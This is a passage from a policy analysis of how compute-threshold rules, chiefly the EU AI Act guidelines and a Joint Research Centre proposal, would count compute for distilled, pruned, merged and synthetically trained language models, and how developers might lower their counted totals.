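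To separate these effects, the team distilled each of six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, into students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. It also held four students fixed and varied the size and training length of their teachers. The teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly, provided their losses were equal. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

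Busbridge and colleagues explain the capacity gap with a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher has a limited budget to spread over many patterns. A larger teacher uses some of that budget on patterns too complex for the student to represent, which leaves less for the patterns the student can learn.

Later experiments found similar limits. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers. A teacher of the student's size, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on as many tokens improved it by only 2.8%. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, studied a method in which the teacher grades the student's own attempts at maths problems. Their smallest student, with half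 a billion parameters, reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. In general, a larger teacher helped only until it was about the student's size.

Lu and Liu disagree with Busbridge and colleagues about how well a teacher's loss predicts its student's performance, which matters for regulation. In their experiments, the teacher's loss predicted how well the student fitted text like its training data, but not how well it did on benchmarks or other kinds of text. On those, students of smaller teachers with higher losses often did better. If Lu and Liu are right, a developer has even less reason to want the largest teacher available.

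*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. The capacity gap appeared on some tasks, but where distillation worked and the larger teacher was much better at the task, its students generally outperformed the smaller teacher's.

### The best teacher when its cost counts

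Busbridge and colleagues also asked which teacher is best when the student and teacher share one compute budget. Their four scenarios count the teacher's training, its inference (running the finished teacher on the student's training text), both or neither. These scenarios closely match the counting rules, although Busbridge and colleagues had accounting in mind rather than law.

| What the budget includes besides the student's training | Nearest counting rule | Best teacher |
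|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Student-only | Whichever gives the student the lowest loss, at any size |
| Teacher's inference | Generation | Small for its ability, trained on as many tokens as possible |
| Teacher's training | Inheritance, without generation compute | Trained on a fixed, compute-efficient number of tokens per parameter |
| Teacher's training and inference | Inheritance | At most slightly larger than the student; at large budgets, trained for unusually long |

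When the budget included inference but not the teacher's training, the best solution was always to train the teacher for as long as possible. The team's software set training at 10¹⁷ tokens, the highest value allowed and thousands of times more than the reference teacher's 20 trillion. No developer has that much text, but a rule that counts a teacher's size and ignores its training still gives developers an incentive to use a smaller teacher and make up for its size by training it for longer.

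In the reference pipeline, the developer could replace its 400-billion-parameter teacher with one of 320 billion. By the team's formula for ordinary training, the smaller teacher would reach the same loss after about 31 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. Training it would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter more than training the larger one. Yet the student's total under the generation rule would drop from 1.16 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵, just low enough to avoid the presumption of systemic risk. The developer would use more compute to produce an equally good student with a lower count, which is gaming unless it mainly wanted a teacher that is cheaper to run.

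The scenarios also show when distillation is worth doing at all. If the budget leaves out the teacher's training, distillation beats ordinary training up to some level of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that level, ordinary training catches up. If the budget includes the teacher's training, ordinary training does at least as well at practically any budget. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, because otherwise an indirect route to a good model would beat the direct one with the same resources. (An appendix says that distillation can halve the compute needed for a 10-billion-parameter student even when the teacher's training counts. This contradicts the main result, and the authors probably meant the scenario that counts only inference.)

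A developer with no other use for a teacher therefore has little reason to train one, regardless of the law. Most developers of large teachers have other uses for them, but an inheritance rule would treat every student as if the developer had built the teacher only for that student.

### What the limits would cost the reference student

Putting the reference student into the two fitted formulas gives a rough idea of what each rule would cost it.

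| How the 30-billion-parameter student learns | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 20 trillion tokens | 1.716 |
| Teacher with 46 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.728 |
| Teacher with 120 billion, trained on 5.6 trillion | 1.717 |
| Teacher with 320 billion, trained on 20 trillion | 1.705 |
| Teacher with 400 billion, trained on 20 trillion | 1.705 |
| Teacher with 640 billion, trained on 20 trillion | 1.706 |
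| Ordinary training, 55 trillion tokens | 1.703 |

The student performs as well with a teacher of 320 billion parameters, the limit under the generation rule, as with one of 400 billion. A teacher of 640 billion doesn't improve the student either, so a developer under the student-only rule would have no reason to build an enormous teacher just because the rule doesn't count it.

Under the inheritance rule, a teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens can have at most 46 billion parameters, but it needs about 75 billion before distillation beats ordinary training. A teacher of 120 billion parameters trained on much less text would fit the same compute budget, but distilling from it would do no better than ordinary training. The developer would do best to drop the teacher and use all the allowed compute on the student. That would be enough to train the student on about 55 trillion tokens, making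 it as good as the distilled one, if the developer could find that much good text. Otherwise the student would be somewhat weaker. Either way, the count would include all the compute behind the model, so the developer would not have gamed the rule.

These predictions are uncertain. Most of the differences are smaller than the formula's 1% error, about 0.017 at this level. The reference student is more than twice the size of any model in the experiments and trains on about 40 times as many tokens. The distillation formula also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, whereas the reference student gets only a quarter of its tokens from the teacher, as ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to generated text but say they cannot be sure. There is stronger support for their finding that ordinary training works better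 once the teacher's training is counted, because they found this for smaller models too.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest that regulators assume reusing an existing model saves up to about ten times the training compute. If regulators multiplied the reference student's own training compute by ten, its total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether its teacher had 46 billion parameters or 400 billion, so a smaller teacher would bring the developer no legal benefit. But the multiplier would be just as high for a student that had learned very little from its teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos admit that estimates of such savings come from experiments not designed to measure them.

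### Many samples from a weak teacher

Loss on web text is a poor guide to reasoning ability. Developers often teach reasoning by training students on worked solutions written by a teacher model, and in 2024 they commonly got these from the strongest model available. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was the best use of a fixed amount of compute. With the compute that a model with 27 billion parameters uses to write one solution, a model with 9 billion can write three. The team had both models solve maths problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained other models on them.

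At the smaller of two budgets, the weak teacher solved 11% more of the problems in the MATH dataset and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but more of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter student still scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, with the weak teacher's solutions than with the strong teacher's. The team repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, matching them by price because Google had not published their sizes. With 35 Flash solutions for every Pro solution, the same student did 31.6% better with Flash's solutions than with Pro's.

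The weak teacher's advantage came from writing more solutions per problem. When both teachers wrote one solution per problem, the strong one produced better students. Checking the answers also helped the weak teacher. Without any check, more than 65% of the solutions from the 9-billion and 27-billion models were wrong, and the strong teacher did slightly better, although Flash still beat Pro under the same condition.

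Bansal and colleagues held constant the same quantity that a generation rule counts. Under that rule, the reference developer can use any teacher, as long as its parameter count times the number of tokens it generates is at most 3.2 × 10²⁴. That allows 10 trillion tokens from a teacher with 320 billion parameters, or 16 trillion from one with 200 billion. If their 2024 result holds at this scale, the developer could meet the limit and get a better student, so the rule would only push developers towards a choice they already had reason to make.

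Research since then supports this most clearly for rephrasing, in which a model rewrites web pages into cleaner training text. The teacher does not need to supply many facts, because the pages already contain them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but that a 70-billion one brought no further gain. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter rephraser raised a student's average score by 3.3 percentage points, and an 8-billion one raised it by 3.7. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that the benefit of a larger rephraser levelled off at only about 1 billion parameters, for students with up to 6.2 billion.

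If the reference developer could use an 8-billion-parameter rephraser, generating 10 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of what the reference teacher uses. A generation rule would then give almost the same total as a student-only rule. The developer would not be gaming the rule, since the small model would really have generated the tokens.

Small teachers do worse when they have to supply the knowledge themselves. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a student to write proofs that code is correct. The student solved 49% of the test problems when trained on data from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model, but only 22% when trained on data from the lighter o4-mini. The experiment used the same procedure for both teachers and did not match their compute, so o4-mini might have narrowed the gap with more samples.

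*ChartVerse* (2026), a paper on reading charts, comes closer to testing quantity against quality. A student trained on 100,000 samples from a teacher with 235 billion parameters beat one trained on 600,000 samples from a teacher with 30 billion. Both teachers are mixture-of-experts models, and the larger one uses many more parameters per token, so the smaller set took more compute to generate if the samples were of similar length. The result might have been closer at equal compute.

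A teacher's own benchmark scores don't reliably predict how good its students will be. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers for reasoning data and got the best students from QwQ-32B, although DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 to 23% on three difficult benchmarks. If a developer switched to a smaller teacher, a regulator could not tell from that alone whether the developer had given up any capability.

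### Discarding less

Under the generation rule, the reference developer could also keep its 400-billion-parameter teacher and reduce its total to 10²⁵ by discarding 3 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. If it discarded none, the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁴.

How much this would hurt the student depends on how much the selection was helping, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025) found that a student trained on selected solutions did better than one trained on everything the teacher had written, although the selected set was about 15 times smaller. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) found much less benefit. A student trained on only the 768 solutions that the teacher had got right without help did barely better than one trained without this filter. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) argues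 that wrong solutions are worth using too, because they show where a model's reasoning is unstable and which mistakes it keeps making.

Developers can also avoid generating answers they would discard. A common way to use several teachers is to have all of them answer every question and keep the best answer. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) instead trains a small routing model to choose a teacher for each question, and only that teacher writes an answer. With four teachers of equal size, this would cut generation compute by about three quarters, before counting the router's own compute. Lawmakers have little reason to object to such savings, which reduce the compute actually used as well as the compute counted under the rules.

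Discarding some of the teacher's output also complicates the choice of a smaller teacher. If a teacher has P parameters and the developer keeps a share r of its output, each token kept takes 2 × P / r FLOP. A teacher half as large therefore saves compute only if the developer keeps more than half the share it would keep from the larger one. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), the best of three models translated 68.9% of a sample of reasoning texts into formal logic without error. The other two could also do the job, but they needed more raw material because more of their output was unusable.

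Under the student-only rule the incentive is the opposite, because a developer can generate and discard as much data as it likes without raising the count. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) shows how this could work. Its method uses a lot of compute to search for solutions and compare good ones with bad ones, then condenses the results into 30,000 training examples, where earlier methods used about 590,000. Fine-tuning a student then took 10 GPU-hours instead of 192. Because of the extra work on the data, the method broke even on total compute only after two students. A developer training a single student would therefore use more compute overall, while the compute counted under a student-only rule would fall by about 95%. The researchers wanted faster experiments, and nothing suggests that they were thinking of a legal threshold.

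### More students under a sharing rule

Under the sharing rule, the developer can bring each student below the EU's threshold by adding students, without changing the teacher or its text. The reference teacher's training and generation take 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With eight students, each one's total, including its share of this compute, is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly over the threshold. With nine, the total falls to 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

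The eight extra students need not be serious products. The developer could train eight models with 1 billion parameters each on the 5 trillion tokens that it kept. Training all eight would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $270,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This would lower the main student's total by about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing its capabilities, so the reduction would be pure gaming.

A regulator could not treat a large family of students as suspicious in itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can spread the cost of preparing a teacher over several uses, which is a good reason to train more than one student. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI.

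Lawmakers could make the trick more expensive by dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to each student's own training compute. The rule would then assign only about 6% of the teacher's compute to the eight small models, and the main student's total would still be about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To bring that total down to 10²⁵, the developer would have to use about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train other students, at a cost of some $30 million. A company that already planned a large range of models would have less to pay. Dividing the teacher's compute by the number of teacher tokens each student uses would not help, because a tiny model can train on the same tokens as a large one.

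The number of students also changes over time. The first student a developer releases is assigned all of the teacher's compute, which puts it far above the threshold. If the ninth student brings all of them below the threshold, the regulator has to decide whether to lift duties that already apply. If the rule counted planned students, a developer could announce nine and release one. If it counted only the students that existed on the release date, the developer could release the eight small models first.

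## Switching to training methods that the rule does not count

Shrinking the teacher or its output lowers a student's compute total gradually, but changing the training method can lower it much more, because counting rules treat some very similar methods differently. Under the EU's guidelines, the total for a trimmed-down copy of the reference teacher includes the teacher's 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the total for a student of the same size trained on the teacher's text is only 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though both small models get much of their ability from the same large training run.

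### Four ways to reuse a large model

*Pruning* removes the parts of a trained model that matter least, such as whole layers or some of the units within each layer. This damages the model, so the developer repairs it by training the remaining parameters for a while, starting from the values they had in the large model.

*Initialisation from existing weights* starts a new training run from an earlier model's parameters instead of random numbers. The developer may copy the whole model, copy only some layers, or combine several models as the experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

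*Merging* averages the parameters of two or more models. The models must have the same shape, and merging usually works only if they were trained from the same base model, because otherwise the same parameter has a different function in each. Merging takes only a few operations per parameter, a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training.

Distillation does not copy the teacher's parameters. The student can start from random parameters and have a different architecture, and its developer needs only the teacher's outputs. An outside company that can query a closed model can therefore distil it, but cannot prune it without access to its parameters. A company that owns the large model can do either, and often does both by pruning the model and then using the original as a teacher to retrain the pruned version.

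One of Epoch AI's examples of efficient distillation shows how closely the methods are related. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Its developers built the initial student by copying every second layer of BERT. When they started from random weights instead and used the same training, the student did noticeably worse. Both models are far too small to reach any legal threshold, but under the EU's approach, copying the layers would add all of BERT's training compute to DistilBERT's total, while a random start would add none of it.

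That is only one comparison at equal training compute, on a model that is tiny by current standards. The EU guidelines contain no evidence on how the methods compare for large models, so it is hard to say how much quality a developer would lose by switching from pruning to distillation.

The extra compute is easier to estimate. Suppose 2 trillion tokens of further training would repair the pruned model. That would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $400,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Distilling the reference student, with generation cut to just under 8 trillion tokens, would take about 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $11 million. The developer would use roughly 28 times as much new compute to bring the regulatory total down from 4.84 × 10²⁵ to just below the threshold. If the two models were equally good and the developer switched mainly to get below the threshold, that would be gaming, and the rule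 would have caused a large waste of compute.

### What the EU guidelines count

The European Commission's general rule is that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts. The Commission gives examples of what is and isn't included, and warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

| Activity | Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing weights | Training behind any weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | |
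| Distillation | Running the teacher to write private synthetic data | Training the teacher |
| Synthetic data | Private data, including samples discarded in selection | Public data, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model itself | Training reward models and value functions |
| Research and testing | | Exploratory research, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
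| Saving memory | | Repeating a calculation instead of storing its result |

A rule could reasonably treat weights and outputs differently. Copied weights come from an identifiable training run, and a model that starts from them starts with much of what that run achieved. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward a student trained on its outputs would be crude, because it would ignore how much the student learned from them. But the rule counts weights just as crudely, since a model that copies two layers from a large model inherits as much compute as one that copies nearly all of them.

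Merged models improve by much less than their combined compute suggests, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study proposes counting a shared base model once and then adding the training unique to each version. If two models share a base of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each has had 10²⁴ FLOP of further training, the merged model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ when the base counts once, which is below the threshold, and 1.6 × 10²⁵ when it counts twice, which is above it. The Commission's text does not settle this explicitly, but counting the base once is the more natural reading, because the developer only trained it once.

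Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute when a developer combines several existing models into one mixture-of-experts model. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would then count together as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule gives 9 × 10²⁵. The researchers acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but they found no evidence that it would become common and preferred the simpler rule.

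A developer can also keep the models separate and send each question to whichever is best at it. The study would not add their compute together, because no parameters change, and the guidelines' rule on combining weights does not obviously apply either. This is an easy alternative if a merged model would cross the threshold, although running several models complicates the product.

Developers could also exploit the distinction between discarded data and failed experiments. They must count the compute used to generate samples they discard, because they needed those samples to find the best ones. But compute for a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results and uses only the lesson learned. Suppose the reference developer generates its 10 trillion tokens in ten equal batches, each with different instructions to the teacher, and keeps the five best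 batches whole. It could describe the other five as failed experiments, which would lower its total from 1.16 × 10²⁵ to 7.6 × 10²⁴. A regulator could answer that the developer had to generate all ten batches to find the best five. The guidelines do not define how different two batches must be to count as separate experiments.

### Reward models and training environments

In reinforcement learning, the scores for a model's attempts may come from a reward model, which a developer trains beforehand to judge answers. Some methods also use a value function, another model that learns during training to predict how well an attempt will turn out.

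The guidelines exempt the training of both, however long it takes, but do not specify whether running a reward model counts. It probably does, since the scores directly affect how the student's parameters change and the general rule covers anything that contributes to capabilities. If a reward model with 400 billion parameters processed 1 trillion tokens of a student's attempts, the forward passes would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

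This exemption could become more important. Epoch AI notes that building a reward model can involve generating and processing millions of responses, and that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The training that reward models guide can also produce large gains relative to the compute it uses. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on GPT-4o with additional reasoning training and had more time to reason. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from the longer reasoning time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training.

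Developers also use models to build training environments for other models. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, generated environments that included tools, tasks and marking rubrics. A task is easy to classify as synthetic data because the student reads it, but a rubric is harder to classify because the student may never see it and only receives the resulting score. Under the Commission's general rule, a developer should probably count the compute for both, but one looking for a lower number could argue that the rubric belongs to an exempt auxiliary system.

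The exemption has a practical justification. One reward model can serve many students, and dividing its training compute among them raises the same problems as dividing a teacher's. But a developer could still count the value functions that it trains alongside a particular student, since they have little use elsewhere, and the Commission exempts those too.

### The Joint Research Centre's test

Erben and colleagues propose a more general test, meant to cope with methods that nobody has invented yet. For any doubtful technique, the developer answers two questions:

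1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if either answer is yes. The reasoning is that data made for one model at one moment is part of that model's training, while data that could train any model is a separate resource, like an encyclopedia.

The test works well for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A count limited to parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute. The test counts all of it, because the program's current ability determined which moves it explored.

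The study's main case of auxiliary models is closer to current practice. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model favour the better of two answers. Tülu and several outside models answered a set of prompts. Another capable model rated the answers, and the institute paired good ones with bad ones. The probability that a frozen copy of Tülu gave each answer then served as a baseline for the training.

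The study excludes the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, ratings and pairs, because other developers could reuse them. It counts the training itself and the frozen copy's forward passes, since the probabilities from those passes are useful only for training this model. The counted compute comes to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the underlying model. Tülu's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

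According to the study, even a regulator with full access to every auxiliary model's records could not work out how much of each model's training to assign to Tülu. Nobody knows how to convert better ratings into an equivalent amount of compute. This is a good argument against adding all of the auxiliary models' training compute to Tülu's total, but a weaker one against counting the forward passes that generated the answers, which anyone with the token counts and model sizes could estimate.

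Another rule lets developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques if together they use less than 20% of total training compute, although the regulator can still demand the figures. The Tülu example falls far below that threshold. For the reference student, the 20% allowance would let the 400-billion-parameter teacher compute probabilities for about 1.1 trillion tokens.

### Why the test favours ready-made text

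Under the Joint Research Centre's test, the reference student's total depends heavily on the form in which the teacher's knowledge arrives.

| How the developer makes the 30-billion-parameter model | EU guidelines | Joint Research Centre test |
|---|---|---|
| Prunes the teacher and retrains on 2 trillion tokens | 4.84 × 10²⁵ | About 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Trains on the teacher's text, kept private | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
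| Trains on the teacher's probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens | 1.96 × 10²⁵ if the forward passes count, otherwise 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 × 10²⁵ |

The test leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher's text, because that text can train any model. But the study lists distillation on a teacher's probabilities among the processes that count. Running the teacher on the whole corpus takes 2 × 400 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to more than five times what it would be with text.

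The distinction looks odd because a teacher has to compute these probabilities anyway to write text, and a developer can save them with almost no extra compute. If the student trains on the text alone, none of the teacher's compute counts. If it also trains on the saved probabilities, the test adds between 4 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on whether the discarded half counts, even though the teacher performed the same operations.

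The two questions also work poorly for probabilities. A fixed teacher gives the same probabilities for a web page regardless of the student's state, so the answer to the second question is no. The developer could store the probabilities and train another student on them if both students divide text into the same tokens. By the study's reasoning about reuse, the probabilities look like a dataset. Yet the study gives this kind of distillation as an example of a process that depends on the model, and its annex lists distillation as an unresolved problem. If a regulator adopted the two questions without the example, a developer could compute all the probabilities in advance and argue that none of that compute counted.

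The test is more consistent about data made during training. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores attempts generated by the student, so the data depends on the student's current state and the compute counts. A developer that wanted a lower total could return to fixed text, or it could put a first model through compute-intensive reinforcement learning, have it generate solutions, and train a second model on those. The second model's total would exclude the first model's reinforcement learning and, under this test, the compute used to generate the solutions. Developers already train students on worked solutions for ordinary technical reasons, so a regulator would struggle to tell which of them are trying to stay under the threshold.

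In its closing remarks, *Training Compute Thresholds* gives several reasons for leaving out reusable synthetic data. One is that the compute behind each sample varies with how many samples the developer rejects. This would be a problem for a rule that counted a fixed amount of compute per sample, but a developer that runs its own teacher model knows how much text it generated, and the Commission tells it to count all of it. The argument is stronger for data from elsewhere. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute those closed models used.

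Another reason for the exclusion is that synthetic data can be reused in later training runs, though this alone can't explain where the study draws the line. A model's weights can also be reused, and when a developer does so, the study counts the training that produced them. The exclusion may be better seen as a concession to what developers can measure, and to fairness between companies that generate data themselves and companies that acquire it.

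The study also acknowledges that its proposal does not fit easily with the AI Act's recital on synthetic data generation. The Commission drew on advice from the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts when it wrote the guidelines. Like the study, it leaves out the training of auxiliary models, but it followed the recital rather than the study's proposal on private synthetic data.

### Whether a teacher's probabilities count in the EU

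The guidelines are less clear about a teacher that supplies only probabilities, because their rule on synthetic data and its example concern generated samples. If the reference student trains on 20 trillion tokens of human writing and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, a developer could argue that the teacher has generated no data, and report 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The teacher's forward passes probably count. The student trains on the probabilities that the teacher outputs, and these determine how the student's parameters change at every step. The Commission says that developers should include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The exemption for distillation covers only the compute used to train the teacher, and the Commission could easily have mentioned the compute used to run it if it had meant to exempt that too. However, the list of exclusions contains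 only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that this compute counts.

The student exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only under the stricter reading, which puts it at 1.96 × 10²⁵. The guidelines' 30% margin of error is too small to cover the difference. But a developer that accepted the stricter reading could use the teacher's probabilities for up to 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens and stay at or below the threshold. The ambiguity is therefore most valuable to developers that use a large teacher throughout training.

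### Whether a distilled model is a new model

The totals so far rest on the assumption that the student is a separate model, which paragraph 23 of the guidelines makes less certain. The Commission observes that distillation, merging and quantisation (storing parameters with fewer digits) make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider develops from that run belongs to the same model. If a distilled student is part of its teacher's lifecycle, it shares the teacher's status as a systemic-risk model, regardless of its own compute total.

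The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring developers who distil or quantise a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP to take the original model's compute into account. This reading concerns the lower threshold, for general-purpose models. If it also applied to the upper threshold, the reference student's total would be at least 5.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The reading makes sense for quantised models, since quantisation keeps the same parameters at lower precision, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' text for a separately trained student. The guidelines leave the teacher's compute out of the narrower count they use for models below the systemic-risk category, and they explicitly exempt the teacher's training from the count for the 10²⁵ threshold. DLA Piper's summary does not mention that exemption.

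The lifecycle paragraph could still support the firm's conclusion in some cases. Much depends on whether the student has had its own large pre-training run, which the guidelines define as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) explains that a provider creates a new model when it carries out a new run of this kind. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that a provider's later development of an existing run never creates a new model, and that the Commission dropped an earlier draft's suggestion that it might.

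The reference student starts from random weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens, so it has almost certainly had its own pre-training run and is a new model. A pruned version of the teacher that is briefly retrained has not had its own pre-training run, so it belongs to the teacher's lifecycle. A student that starts from random weights but trains only briefly, and entirely on the teacher's outputs, falls between these two cases. Its general capabilities come almost entirely from the teacher, and it is unclear whether its short run would count as foundational.

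The guidelines exempt the training of a distillation parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently expected that a parent and its student might sometimes be the same model, as when a model trains on its own earlier outputs. The phrase plausibly means that a model's training does not count a second time when the model also serves as a teacher. Read literally, it would let a developer leave out the model's own training, but that can't be right because the guidelines require developers to count all compute that updates the model's parameters.

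A provider may sometimes want its student to count as a modified version of an older model rather than a new one. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance thinks the lifecycle paragraph supports an argument that a provider keeps this grace period when it modifies an older model. A company with an old teacher could therefore prefer pruning until August 2027 and distillation afterwards.

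The incentives are different again for a company that prunes somebody else's open model. Under the guidelines, an outside company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the reference teacher, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the pruned 30-billion-parameter model on about 89 trillion tokens. A company that retrained the pruned model on 2 trillion tokens would normally have no provider duties, so the compute behind the copied weights would not matter. If the same company distilled the teacher into a new model, it would become a provider, and because the new model would count as 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have systemic-risk duties too.

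The limit is much lower if the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute. For a systemic-risk model, it is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the pruned model would reach after about 19 trillion tokens. The one-third test is also only indicative, because a company ultimately becomes a provider by changing the model significantly. DLA Piper warns that fine-tuning can significantly change a model's capabilities with far less compute. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

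Under the EU's boundary, the teacher's owner can thus get a small model out of the systemic-risk category by distilling it, while an outsider with access to the weights does better by pruning. Disputes over the boundary may stay private for some time. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mainly worked through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient.

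## Moving data generation to affiliates and data vendors

The reference developer runs its own teacher, so it knows how large the teacher is and how many tokens it discarded. But a developer can also have a sister company or contractor run the teacher, pay for access to a model through an API (a connection over which customers send prompts and pay by the token), or buy a finished dataset from a vendor. The developer may then not know how much computation went into generating the text, and under a carelessly worded law it may not have to count that computation.

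If a law counted the computation "that the developer uses" to generate training data, the reference developer could transfer its teacher to a subsidiary, buy the 5 trillion tokens from it and report 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.16 × 10²⁵. If the law counted the computation "used to generate the data", the developer would still have to report 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the transfer.

### Who knows the two numbers

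Calculating generation compute requires the teacher's active parameter count (P) and the number of tokens it generated (D), including discarded ones. When a developer outsources data generation, one company often knows P and another knows D.

| Who runs the teacher | Who knows P | Who knows D |
|---|---|---|
| Sister company | The group | The group |
| Contractor | The contractor, and the developer if their contract requires it | The same |
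| API seller | The seller | The seller and the developer |
| Dataset vendor | The vendor | The vendor |

An API customer can calculate D from its bills, but sellers of closed models usually keep P secret. The buyer of a dataset can count the tokens it received but not the ones the vendor threw away. If the vendor made the dataset by querying another company's API, the API seller knows P, the vendor knows D, and the developer of the student model knows neither.

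A student-only rule leaves out generation compute no matter who runs the teacher, so moving generation to an affiliate or vendor doesn't change the count. A generation rule can cover all four arrangements if lawmakers write it to count the compute used to produce the data, whoever produced it, but someone has to supply an estimate of that compute. An inheritance rule also requires the teacher's training compute, which a vendor using someone else's closed model can't provide. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a customer who bought a few million tokens from an API should inherit the compute of a frontier model's entire training run.

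A sharing rule would be the hardest to apply to purchased data. A vendor with ten customers would have to tell each of them how many student models the other nine had trained, which few vendors would want to disclose. Every new sale could also lower the compute totals of models already on the market.

### The European definition of a provider

In the EU, the duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. In the European Commission's example, if actor A has actor B develop a model for it and A places the model on the market, A is the provider. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by paying a contractor to train the whole student model or write some of its data. When a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator. According to the Commission's FAQ,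 these examples cover collaborative development and third-party arrangements, though the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment.

The guidelines' rule on private synthetic data determines which computation counts, while the words "on behalf of" determine only who is responsible for the student. The rule is not limited to forward passes that the provider ran itself, so the natural reading is that the computation counts under all four arrangements. A buyer would have only a weak argument that a dataset on sale to anyone is "publicly accessible" and therefore exempt, because the exemption is meant for data that developers may not recognise as synthetic, and a company that buys a synthetic dataset knows that it is synthetic.

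The same phrase matters when another company works on the student itself, because work done on the provider's behalf remains part of the same model's lifecycle. If a sister company did the student's reinforcement learning at the developer's request, the compute would probably still count towards the developer's model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made a modification.

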